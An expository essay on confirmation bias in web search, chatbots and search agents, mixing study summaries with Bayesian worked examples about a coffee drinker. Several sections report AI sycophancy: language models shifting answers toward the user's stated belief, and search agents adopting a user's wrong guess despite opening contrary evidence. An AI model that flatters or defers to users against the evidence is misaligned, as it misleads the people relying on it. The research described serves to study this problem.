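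These audits suggest that queries matter more than search history, but different sources can share a viewpoint, and a single website can publish opposing ones. Urminsky says that opposite queries about caffeine sometimes brought up different pages from the same site, because the site published whatever people wanted to read. An audit that compared only sources would have missed the difference between those pages.

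Ekström and colleagues measured viewpoints more directly by entering their 48 queries into Google and having a third group of people rate the political leaning of the top six results for each. The leaning of the query explained 36.3% of the variation in the leaning of the results, a correlation of about 0.60. If a person's politics affected the results only through the query, politics and results would correlate at about 0.2 to 0.4 (0.60 times each correlation between politics and query choice). This estimate may be too high for ordinary searches, because the queries were slanted by design. Google also returns some of the same pages for quite different queries, which partly offsets differences in wording.

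### When the query contains a false claim

People also search Google for rumours and conspiracy theories, and an engine that matches their words may make a false claim look respectable. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, in *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, compared neutral and conspiratorial queries on two topics over a week in January 2026. The first was chemtrails, the idea that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to change the weather or climate. The second was 15-minute cities, a plan to put daily needs close to people's homes, which some people believe is a plot to monitor and control residents.

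The AI summaries differed notably between the two kinds of query, especially when a query used a less familiar part of the theory or wording that suggested belief, such as "15 minute city segregation". Most summaries for conspiratorial queries rejected the theory, though often by doing little more than calling it "misinformation". But 12.5% of the summaries about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Presenting both sides would help someone who searched for "benefits of caffeine", but it is a mistake when one side is false.

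Google did better on chemtrails, where its summaries rarely mentioned the theory. After researchers criticised its results on that topic in 2015, Google had demoted some of them. Kasianenko and colleagues take this as evidence that Google can build effective safeguards when it chooses to. A Google spokesperson told them that the summaries, like ordinary search, are meant to match web content to "the words in your query", which is close to how Leung and Urminsky describe the problem. The comparison covers only two topics and does not test whether anyone believed the summaries.

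Searching for a false claim can weaken belief in it. In a second experiment, after the one on Zainichi Koreans and welfare described earlier, Kobayashi and colleagues gave people different goals for their search. Searching reduced false belief on average whatever the goal. Belief fell most among people who were inclined to believe the claim and whose goal was to confirm it.

This does not fit well with the idea that biased searchers find what they are looking for. One explanation is that most ways of searching for a specific false statistic lead to pages that correct it. Leung and Urminsky expect no narrow search effect when the search engine returns balanced information however the query is worded, or when people's views are too firm to change. Although searching corrected participants' beliefs about the figure, it made them feel more negative towards South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, perhaps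 because of what else they read.

### Asking a chatbot

People tend to type a few keywords into a search engine but write whole sentences to a chatbot, and a sentence has more room for an opinion. The chatbot then writes a single answer, so users no longer have ten links to compare.

The early experiments used systems that are now outdated. In Leung and Urminsky's third study, 774 people read a GPT-3.5 answer to one of two opposite queries. On gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart. For caffeine, the paper reports a d of 0.1 and p < 0.001. These cannot both be right, because with about 97 people in each group, p < 0.001 would require a d of nearly 0.5. The 0.1 may be a 1.0 with the decimal point misplaced.

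The chatbot's answers acknowledged the other side. For example, an answer about caffeine's benefits ended with a warning about insomnia and a fast heartbeat. Urminsky concludes that a caveat at the end is not enough to balance several paragraphs favoring one side. That seems right, but no group read the same answers without the caveat, so the study can't show how much the caveat helped.

An AI system can also rewrite a slanted query before searching. Leung and Urminsky saw Microsoft's Bing, which had recently added GPT-4, change "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". Urminsky says the narrow search effect disappeared on topics where Bing did this. But Bing did not do it consistently, and the effect remained in an experiment on caffeine.

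Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether chat changes the questions people ask. They randomly assigned 115 people to web search, a chatbot, or a chatbot that linked to its sources. All three drew on the same 47 documents, 18 in favour of a policy, 20 against and 9 neutral. Participants made at least three queries about universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student debt, then wrote a short essay. Those who used chat wrote more biased queries. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made the bias worse.

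The documents were the same for everyone in the first experiment, so the way people searched must have caused the extra bias. Their prior beliefs may not explain all of it. In a conversation, each query can build on the previous answer, so a slight lean in the first message may grow. The chatbots were from 2023, but the finding is mainly about how people write, which may have changed less than the models have.

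People may also ask narrow questions because they don't know what else to ask. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, had people in New York and New Jersey choose from a catalogue of several thousand live events, using filters, a chatbot or both. Chat users could not see a menu of event types, so they guessed what the catalogue contained, searched too narrowly and often asked for things it didn't have. People who had both tools valued their chosen event about 22% more than people with only the chatbot, and newer models made no significant difference. The study covered events rather than viewpoints, but a coffee drinker who has never heard that caffeine affects bone density similarly won't ask about it.

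A message to a chatbot can hint at the writer's belief or demand agreement with it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) sorts messages into five levels by how strongly they presuppose a claim. Neutral messages include "Is it true that" followed by the claim. Mild ones open with phrases such as "It has come to my attention that", and the strongest demand text that presents the claim as an undeniable fact. One neutral template asks to learn more about "how" the claim is so, which arguably takes the claim for granted. If researchers can miss a presupposition while trying to avoid one, ordinary users will almost certainly miss some too.

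Current models still respond to such cues. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to align an answer with the user's preferences rather than with the truth. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 questions, with the user's opinion worded in 21 ways. The opinion influenced every model, large or small. How readily a model followed opinions was distinct from how much the wording affected it, so a test that uses only one wording can miss part of the problem.

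Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, tested six models with 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. In half of the prompts, the user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question without requesting support or criticism. Each belief appeared in opposite versions, so a model that ignored the user's opinion and always answered yes or no would agree with the user half the time. The models systematically shifted their answers towards the framing of the prompt, even on factual questions. In the other prompts, the user told the model to support or challenge a belief, and following those instructions is less clearly a fault.

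Siding with the user is only sometimes an error. If the model's first answer was wrong and the user is right, siding with the user improves the answer, and on abortion there may be no agreed answer to depart from. How much the agreement damages the user's beliefs depends on what they think it means. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a perfectly logical user could be misled. The chatbot picks examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were true, but the user assumes they are typical of the world.

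Users can quickly become overconfident when they treat examples chosen to fit their guess as random ones. Suppose a hidden rule allows any whole number from 1 to 10, and a user suspects that it allows only even ones. If the examples were random, a given even number would have a probability of 1/5 under the user's rule and 1/10 under the wider one, for a likelihood ratio of 2. Five even numbers would then raise the odds 32-fold and take the user from 50% to 97% sure. But a chatbot that picks numbers to suit the user's guess would produce even ones under either rule, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and the user should still be at 50%. The coffee drinker makes the same mistake by treating the articles found with "benefits of caffeine" as a random sample.

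An experiment tested this prediction by having people interact with chatbots while trying to work out a rule about numbers. An unmodified GPT chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one that researchers had instructed to provide confirming evidence. Other participants received random sequences that fitted the true rule, so they saw numbers that broke the rule they had guessed. A number rule is very different from a political or medical question, but it has the advantage that nobody has a personal stake in it.

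### When an agent does the searching

A user who hands a search to an AI agent no longer writes the queries, but can still affect them by mentioning a guess. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* tested this with small collections of invented documents about invented people and events. In one condition, the agent received only a question, such as who wrote a certain set of tables. In another, the user added a wrong name, said they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. The agent could search for or open documents up to eight times in total.

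The table shows how much the wrong guess lowered each model's accuracy and how much less often the model found or opened a document supporting the right answer. All figures are in percentage points, and negative values mean a slight rise.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding the evidence | Drop in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
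| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The two GPT-5.6 models come closest to the narrow search effect. Luna often repeated the user's wrong name in its queries, and the search tool, which matched keywords, returned more documents that supported that name. An agent asked to check a name would naturally search for it, so this may not reflect any preference for confirming evidence. With a keyword tool, searching for the wrong name could by itself hide the right answer. Agents with a better search engine might be less affected.

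The other losses are harder to attribute to the search, because Haiku and GLM-5 opened the correcting evidence almost as often as before and still gave more wrong answers. They may have deferred to the user. Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu, who ran the test, say that confirmation bias, trust in the user and sycophancy could each produce these results. When the agents had to make their own first guess, the effects were smaller and less consistent. This suggests that deference matters, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the agents' guesses differed from the user's and were sometimes right.

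Some deference to a user's guess is reasonable, since people who offer one often know something, and a correct guess generally improved accuracy. The collections also contained balanced sets of documents for the right and wrong names, so a hint could have decided a close case. But the documents must have contained enough evidence for a model to reject a wrong guess, because the two Sonnet models and Opus 5 almost never adopted the wrong name after opening the evidence against it.

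Xiao and Yu also told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. This raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23.0 points and GLM-5's by 30.1, although GLM-5 opened the opposing evidence hardly more often. MiniMax opened it more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Finding the opposing evidence was evidently only part of the task for these agents, as it is for people who read both sides and judge them unequally.

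The models that resisted a user's wrong guess were still affected by the order of the search results. In a separate test, Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two conflicting documents on the first page of results. Putting the misleading one first made Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 give the wrong answer 15 to 26 percentage points more often.

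## When favouring agreeable sources is reasonable, and when it misleads

Suppose the coffee drinker opens a website, reads that one cup a day dissolves the bones, and closes the page. This selective reading is probably good judgement. Everything the drinker knows counts against the claim, and a site that prints it is more likely to be careless than uniquely well informed. The essay *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) questions the idea that people evolved an instinct to defend their group's worldview, and treats the bias as ordinary reasoning gone wrong. Some theorists go further and argue that much of the bias is sound reasoning.

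### Testing what one expects to find

Much of the research on confirmation bias goes back to a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 young adults that 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three numbers and hearing whether each fitted. People typically guess something like "numbers going up by two", try 6, 8, 10, hear that it fits, try a few more of the same kind and announce their guess. But the rule was "increasing numbers", and only six of the 29 found it without first announcing a wrong one.

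Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that this behaviour need not be an attempt to protect the guess. They call it a positive test strategy, which means checking cases where the answer should be yes if the guess is right. Such a check can refute a guess, as it would have refuted "going up by two" if 6, 8, 10 had not fitted the rule. Such sets always fitted because Wason had deliberately chosen a rule broad enough to include them all.

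The advice to test the opposite would backfire if the rule were narrower than the guess. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", someone who guessed "going up by two" could have discovered the mistake by trying 1, 3, 5. This is a positive test, because the set fits the guess. Sets that don't go up by two would never have exposed the mistake, because they fit neither the guess nor the rule.

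Klayman and Ha also work out which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong guess. Let t be the share of all cases that have the property in question, and suppose that the guess picks out about the same share. Then:

chance that a positive test refutes the guess = chance that a negative test refutes it × (1 − t) / t

Suppose the coffee drinker sleeps badly one night in five and blames afternoon coffee, which they drink about one day in five. Here t is 0.2, so checking a day with afternoon coffee is four times as likely to reveal an exception as checking a day without it. For a disease that affects 1% of people, the factor is 99. Most things that people try to explain are fairly rare, so looking where one expects to find them is usually efficient.

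Increasing sets are also rare, at about one in six, but the formula doesn't help in Wason's puzzle because the usual guess is much narrower than the rule. In a later version, experimenters called sets that fitted the rule DAX and all others MED. People then looked for two rules, ran positive tests of each and did much better.

This defence covers only tests that could show the guess is wrong. Searching for "benefits of caffeine" is not such a test, because it brings up favourable pages whether or not caffeine is good for you. "Does caffeine cure migraine" is a better test, because the results may show that it doesn't.

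### Doubting a source because it disagrees

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argue that a reader who can't check a newspaper's reports directly should judge its quality partly by whether those reports fit what the reader already has reason to believe. This gives newspapers an incentive to slant their reports towards what their readers expect.

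Suppose the drinker is 90% sure that three cups a day are safe and finds an unfamiliar site. They think the site is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right nine times in ten, or no better than a coin toss. The site reports that three cups are dangerous. The drinker would expect this report from a reliable site 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) and from a coin-toss site 50% of the time. Their estimate of the chance that the site is reliable should therefore fall from 50% to 26%. A report that three cups are safe should have raised it to 62%.

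The drinker should also become less sure about coffee, going from 90% to 79%. Distrust reduces the effect of the contrary report but doesn't turn it into support for the drinker's view.

Now suppose the site publishes three more reports that three cups are dangerous, each based on fresh evidence. A coin-toss site would rarely produce four matching reports. The drinker should now think there is only a 44% chance that coffee is safe, and a 51% chance that the site is reliable. The drinker has to consider the two questions together, because if coffee is dangerous, the site was right all along.

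A drinker who keeps separate estimates for coffee and the site, and forgets the link between them, does much worse. After four reports they are still 62% sure that coffee is safe, and they give the site only a 9% chance of being reliable. Both drinkers had good reason to doubt the first report, but the forgetful one keeps doubting the site after its consistent reports should have restored some trust. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) discuss an explanation of the bias that uses a similar simplification, and note that it may fit only some situations.

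This argument depends on the drinker's 90% being well founded. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang model people who learn which sources to trust by comparing their reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in whom people trust, and can make them overconfident in their own judgement. The disagreements can be about as large when people see diverse sources as when they see only like-minded ones. Seeing more varied sources may therefore do little to help someone who judges them all with the same biased reasoning.

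### The death penalty experiment

The best-known evidence of biased interpretation is the death penalty experiment mentioned earlier, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe it in detail in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* The participants were 48 Stanford students with firm views, half for the death penalty and half against. They read the two conflicting studies and criticisms of both. They used scales from −8 to 8 to rate the studies and to report how far their own views had moved.

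Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. After reading both, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

Lord and colleagues accepted that a reader may reasonably rate studies unequally, for instance by demanding more of one that reports a herbal cure for cancer. They objected to discounting a study because of a belief and then counting the remaining evidence as fresh support for that same belief.

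Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people can be correct to move in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and they agree on how likely the evidence is in each case, then under Bayes' rule both must move in the same direction. But they may interpret the evidence differently if they disagree about something else. For example, two people see an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

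They imagine Alice, who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime and also 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that studies usually find the truth when the experts are right, but could support either side when the experts are wrong. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest to her that the experts are wrong, which makes her more confident in her own view. With their numbers, her confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to about 88%, while that of Bob, who holds the opposite beliefs, drops from 20% to about 12%.

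Jern and colleagues say the results can't rule out that the Stanford students reasoned like this, but they don't claim that the students did. They say the same of a 1992 study in which people received two conflicting reports on whether coffee was linked to a disease. People who didn't drink coffee became more convinced of a link, while heavy coffee drinkers didn't change their minds.

They then controlled the background beliefs in an experiment that asked 417 people to diagnose a patient from a chart of how common four diseases were, followed by two contradictory test results. Among people who also had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain when that was the correct response. In a control group, where certainty should not have changed, 22% became more certain. Without the extra question, the most common response was to become less certain, even where that was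 wrong. People seem capable of this reasoning, but many don't do it.

Brody and colleagues go further in a paper dated June 2026, claiming that the 1979 result is consistent with Bayesian updating and so "cannot be viewed as irrational". They imagine five possible answers in a row. One person is 96% sure of the second and another is 96% sure of the fourth, but noisy evidence gradually points to the third. Their beliefs can move further apart for a while before converging.

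This shows that divergence is possible but not that it explains the experiment. Without the noise, each person's calculated confidence in their own answer rises from 96% to only about 97% before it falls. That rise comes from ruling out the first and fifth answers, and the students had nothing comparable to rule out.

There may also be less polarisation to explain than Brody and colleagues assume. The 1979 experiment had no control group and relied on people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern when they repeated it with 118 people and the same questions. But they say that no replication comparing attitudes measured before and after has found polarisation.

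Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned 683 people to read two reports, each of which favoured deterrence, opposed it or was inconclusive. Reading two favourable reports rather than two opposing ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. People who read one report on each side ended about 0.3 of a point higher than those who read two inconclusive reports. This held for both groups, but the difference was statistically significant only for opponents, whose belief moved away from their original view. A later note, *Errata*, lists eight corrections to the paper, none of which changes its conclusions.

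Other work suggests that real polarisation is uncommon. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* describes it as a real but infrequent result of reading mixed evidence. In *Confronting core issues*, researchers used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions, and attitudes polarised only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

The unequal ratings did replicate, with a difference of about three points on each side. People evidently give lower ratings to studies they disagree with but still shift somewhat towards their conclusions, much like the coffee drinker who went from 90% to 79%.

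### When an agreeable source is the better choice

Brody and colleagues also ask which source readers should consult when they can choose, for instance which newspaper to read about future energy prices. In their model, the source that minimises the chance of a wrong conclusion leans towards whatever the reader already thinks more likely, and it leans further the more confident the reader is. The model uses quantum probability, in which the order of evidence can matter, but ordinary probability is enough to show how this lean can arise.

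Suppose the drinker is 80% sure that coffee does more good than harm and can read one article before deciding whether to keep drinking it. A friendly site praises coffee 95% of the time if it is good and 60% of the time if it is bad. A critical site praises it 40% of the time if it is good and 5% of the time if it is bad.

| | Friendly site | Critical site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of praise | 88% | 33% |
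| Belief that coffee is good, after praise | 86% | 97% |
| Belief that coffee is good, after a warning | 33% | 72% |
| Average later belief | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of deciding wrongly | 16% | 20% |

The critical site wouldn't help with this decision, because it warns so routinely that the drinker would carry on after reading a warning, and the chance of a mistake would stay at the original 20%. The friendly site warns so rarely that a warning would change the drinker's mind. Someone who began 50% sure would do equally well with either site.

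The advantage disappears if the friendly site never publishes a warning or if the drinker doesn't know how each site leans. Brody and colleagues assume that sources are noisy but not deceptive, and they warn that a dishonest source could exploit a reader who prefers sources that agree with them.

### Why choosing a source should not change the average

Both sites in the table leave the drinker's average belief at 80%, and this is no accident. Let H be the claim and let e stand for any report that a source might print. Bayes' rule gives the later belief as

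P(H | e) = P(H and e) / P(e)

To find the expected later belief, multiply each possible later belief by the chance of that report and add up the results:

sum of P(e) × P(H | e) = sum of P(H and e) = P(H)

The P(e) terms cancel. The last step works because the source must print one of the possible reports, counting silence as a report. The answer doesn't depend on the source's slant, so a reader who correctly allows for how a source selects its material can't expect to become more convinced by choosing a friendly one. If the reader already knows what a source will print, reading it should not change their belief.

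The average uses the reader's own probabilities for each report, so selection misleads a reader on average only when those probabilities don't properly account for it. Suppose the drinker reads the friendly site but treats praise and warnings as equally strong, with a likelihood ratio of 4 either way. Praise then raises their belief from 80% to 94%, and a warning lowers it to 50%. Since praise is much more common, their belief after reading averages 89%.

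People break this rule in experiments. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) gave participants data that competing explanations could account for. Most commonly, participants put full weight on whichever explanation fitted the data best, and they often became more certain whatever the data were. The coffee drinker would do the same by taking a favourable article as good science and an unfavourable one as proof that the critics are desperate.

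### Illustration: four supportive articles

The numbers in this illustration and the next are invented. A reader who is 50% sure of a claim finds four supportive articles on one site, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Taken at face value, the articles multiply the odds by 16 and raise the reader's confidence to 94%. If the reader knows that the site publishes only supportive articles, their number is not evidence for the claim, as in the "benefits of caffeine" example, and the reader's confidence stays at 50%.

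Most sites are probably less extreme. A site might print every supportive study but only half of the opposing ones. If two-thirds of studies support a claim when it is true and one-third do when it is false, 80% of the site's articles will be supportive if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. Each supportive article then has a ratio of 1.6 instead of 2, and four of them raise the reader's confidence to 87%. An opposing article on this site deserves slightly more weight than it would elsewhere.

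A reader who discounts perfectly can still learn very little. Someone who reads only the first site, for example, will stay at 50%. They haven't been misled, but they could have learned more elsewhere.

### Illustration: ten articles and a mild preference

Now the reader chooses the articles. They start at 60% and pick agreeing articles over opposing ones at 1.92 to 1, the average preference in the older choice experiments. The reader takes each article at face value, and each has a ratio of 1.5 in favour of its own side.

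Of ten articles, on average about 6.6 will agree and 3.4 will disagree, a surplus of 3.15. For a reader who gets that average surplus, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5^3.15, or about 5.4, which is a belief of about 84%. But the surplus varies from reader to reader, and the average belief across many readers is about 79%. With an even mix, the expected change in the log odds is zero.

A second reader with the same preference who starts at 40% will drift to about 16%. The two readers began 20 points apart and are now almost 70 points apart, although neither read a false article or avoided the other side altogether. In this loop, belief guides what people read, and the reading strengthens the belief. The loop would speed up if people chose more one-sidedly as they became surer, but experiments on confidence have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

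Reading agreeable sources need not make people's views more extreme if they average what they read instead of adding it up. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) models how opinions spread between people, and in that model contact with like-minded people polarises opinion only if people also process evidence in a biased way. That makes sense if people simply move towards the views around them, since ten mildly favourable articles would then leave a mildly favourable reader's view unchanged. Adding up makes more sense when each article brings new evidence, which articles about coffee often don't.

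### Do readers discount?

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked people to estimate an unknown number from computer-generated clues. Some people saw four independent clues. Others saw the first clue and three averages, each combining the first clue with one of the other three.

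The two sets contain the same information, because anyone who knows the first clue can work out the others from the averages. The correct estimate gives each original clue a weight of 25%. Averaging the four displayed numbers gives the first clue 62.5% and each of the others 12.5%. Many participants made this kind of mistake, though some corrected for the overlap completely. Drawing attention to the overlap helped, so difficulty with arithmetic did not explain all the errors.

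Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found something similar with written articles in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019). People read several articles that took one side of a question and one that took the other. For some readers, the majority articles drew on different original sources, while for others they all relied on the same one. Both groups were about equally persuaded.

The participants in both studies had the information they needed to discount repeated information, but many didn't use it. Searchers often have less to go on, because it may not be clear that pages share a source.

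### Misreading what one finds

Even a fair sample of arguments won't correct someone who misreads them. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, did more to refute them and judged them weaker. Checking surprising arguments more closely is sensible, but weak arguments for what people already believe then get less scrutiny.

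Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled where this can lead in *First Impressions Matter* (1999). A person in the model receives a series of signals, each more likely to be right than wrong. The person sometimes misreads a signal against their current belief as support for it, without realising it.

Suppose each article is right 60% of the time (a ratio of 1.5) and the reader currently favours the wrong answer. Then 40% of articles support their belief and 60% contradict it. If the reader misreads a share q of the contradicting articles as supportive, the share that appears supportive is 0.4 + 0.6q. When q is greater than one-sixth, this share exceeds one-half, so more reading tends to make the reader surer of the wrong answer. They may never correct it, however much accurate evidence they see. A lucky run of opposing articles could still move them to the right answer, and the same bias would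 then favour the truth.

*Biased processing and opinion polarization* (2022) also finds a threshold. It combines an experiment on energy arguments with a model that varies the strength of biased processing. As the bias grows, the effect changes sharply from making attitudes milder to making them more extreme. Whether mixed evidence polarises people therefore depends on the strength of the bias, which may be why the experiments on real polarisation so often find none.

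Misreading articles can do similar damage to choosing them selectively. In the illustration with ten articles, a reader who took an even mix but misread about a third of the opposing articles as support would drift as far as the reader who chose agreeable articles over opposing ones at 1.92 to 1. An even mix therefore protects only readers who interpret the articles reasonably well.

### Reasonable for what purpose?

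People can have good reasons to keep a belief that are unrelated to whether it is true. In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) model the downsides of changing one's mind, including mental effort, lost status and trouble with friends. In their simulations, simulated people who weigh these downsides against the evidence show both confirmation bias and polarisation. A politician who ignores an awkward study to avoid these downsides may be acting sensibly, but that doesn't make their belief more likely to be true. People can also misjudge the downsides. Hyland and Albarracin cite research in which US partisans expected much more backlash from their own side for dissenting than they received (d of about 0.87).

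For someone who wants the truth, favouring agreeable sources is easiest to defend when they have reasons to trust a source that don't depend on the question at issue. A coffee drinker can reasonably prefer a heart clinic's website to a supplement seller's if the clinic has been right about things the drinker could check. But if they trust the clinic only because it says coffee is safe, they can't also treat that claim as good evidence that coffee is safe.

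The defence is weaker for choosing what to search for. *Ideological Bayesians* points out that the usual proof that Bayesian reasoners reach the truth assumes they use all of their evidence. Real people attend to some questions and ignore others. If what they see influences which questions they ask, their beliefs can drift in a predictable direction even though they answer each question correctly. A coffee drinker who reads about antioxidants and then looks up only their benefits may evaluate every page fairly and still end up with too favourable a view of coffee.

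To correct for this, the drinker would have to estimate what a different query would have found, but the results page gives them little help.

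## Changing the search page: prompts, warning labels and broader results

Researchers have tried to help searchers by prompting them to think about their query, labelling or hiding some links, and broadening the results. Most of these changes affect what people click or look at. There is less evidence that they change what people believe, and almost none that they make beliefs more accurate.

### Searching again, or thinking again

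Someone whose search returns ten pages in praise of caffeine might notice that they are one-sided and try a broader query. To test this, Leung and Urminsky had 130 people rate caffeine's health effects, write a query and search, then asked half of them to search again. If the second search had reduced the influence of prior beliefs, people's first and final ratings should have been less closely correlated. The correlation was instead higher after two searches (0.73) than after one (0.58), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

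With about 65 people in each group, these correlations are rough. Within a 95% margin of error, the results are consistent with a second search lowering the correlation from 0.58 to about 0.50, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. The prompt may have had little effect because it only asked people to search again, and someone who doesn't see their first query as slanted has no reason to search differently.

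In another experiment, Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to google either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before the search, they asked half of the participants to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite query. The others got this question only after rating caffeine.

Participants who got the question late gave an average rating of 5.16 on the 7-point scale after the benefits search and 3.49 after the risks search. For those who got it early, the averages were 4.76 and 3.89. Asking the question early cut the gap from 1.67 points (d of about 1.16) to 0.87 (d of about 0.59).

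The question gave people no new information about caffeine. It seems to have led them to discount what they found, which is the right response to results that the query selected. However, they may also have taken it as a hint that the researchers wanted a moderate answer. If a search engine asked such a question before every search, users would probably soon stop reading it.

A more lasting remedy might be to raise people's intellectual humility, the ability to recognise that their beliefs may be wrong and their knowledge limited. In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) cite research finding that people with high intellectual humility put more effort into finding information, spend more time on opposing arguments and are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, whichever side they support. But these people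 probably differ from others in many ways, so the research doesn't show that reminding others to be humble would make them search the same way. Rieger and colleagues favour teaching people skills they can keep using after the lesson, but did not test such training.

### Warning labels and hidden links

Rieger and colleagues tested a more forceful approach. Their first experiment had 282 participants, most of whom held firm views on whether milk is healthy, homework is beneficial, people should become vegetarian or students should wear uniforms. Each person saw 12 search results in random order, six on each side of the question.

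For one group, the page hid the four results that most strongly supported the participant's view. A warning about confirmation bias replaced each one, with advice to choose something else. To see the result, participants had to click a button to confirm that they were aware of the risk. For a second group, the same warning hid four results picked at random. A third group saw an ordinary page. The second experiment, with 307 people and new search results on the same topics, added groups who saw the warnings with no results hidden.

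The table shows what share of people's clicks went to results that agreed with them.

| Page | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 53% |
| Warnings on agreeing results, which were hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Warnings on agreeing results, which stayed visible | not tested | 41% |
| Warnings on random results, which were hidden | 55% | 56% |

Half of the results on every page agreed with the participant, so a person clicking at random would make 50% of their clicks on agreeing results, on average. On the ordinary pages, people were already fairly close to that, and the 53% in the second experiment was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. Hiding the agreeing results led people to open almost twice as many opposing results as agreeing ones, which goes beyond removing a preference. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that the best mix is unknown and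 probably depends on what a person already knows.

The second experiment was meant to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of hiding results. Results with a warning made up a third of the page and drew 24% of clicks when visible and 12% when hidden. Of the people with hidden results, 56% never uncovered any. This was more common among people who did badly on a short test of whether they check a tempting wrong answer (68%) than among those who did well (47%).

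Many participants, then, may have opened whatever was easiest to reach without weighing the warning. Hiding results also kept people away from those the page had picked at random, for which the warning was often false. Rieger and colleagues worry that hiding steers people instead of helping them think, and that someone could use it to steer them away from anything. They recommend warnings without hiding, which seemed to put people off only when the warnings were correct.

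The worry about hiding is well founded, but the case for warnings alone is weaker than it sounds. Rieger and colleagues don't report a separate test of the drop from 53% to 41%. Judging by their standard errors, its p-value would be about 0.016, above the 0.005 threshold they set to account for testing ten hypotheses. The test of whether misplaced warnings work differently with and without hiding also missed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.02.

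Neither kind of warning had a detectable effect on attitudes or on how accurately people judged the one-sidedness of their own clicks. In the second experiment, people who opened at least one result moved an average of 0.84 points away from their original view on a seven-point scale, while the 104 people who opened nothing moved 1.01 points. Titles and snippets may have changed their minds, or people who give a strong rating once may tend to give a milder one next time. Either way, much of the attitude change seems to have had little to do with clicks, the behavior the warnings altered.

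Putting warnings on agreeing results is also difficult in practice because it requires information about what the searcher thinks. The participants had just stated their opinions, but a coffee drinker who searches for "caffeine" has not, and might not want the search engine to infer them.

A warning about the page itself avoids this. Cau and Tintarev cite a 2017 study by Epstein and colleagues in which alerts about slanted rankings reduced the rankings' influence on opinion. The alerts also led people to click more, search for longer and look further down the list.

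### Labelling each result's viewpoint

A search engine could also leave the advice out and label each result as for, against or neutral. Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* with 203 people who had strong views on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. Some saw plain results, some saw labeled results, and others saw labeled results with highlights that explained each label by marking the words that had most influenced the software's choice.

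Wu and colleagues measured the variety of people's clicks with the Shannon index:

H = −(a ln a + b ln b + c ln c)

Here a, b and c are the shares of a person's clicks that went to "for", "against" and "neutral" results. A share of zero adds nothing to H. H is 0 if all clicks went to one category and about 1.10 if they were split evenly among the three.

People clicked on more varied results with either kind of label than with plain results, and adding explanations had no detectable effect. The difference between labeled and plain results was largest on balanced pages, where the average index was 0.24 for plain results, 0.55 with labels and 0.63 with labels and explanations.

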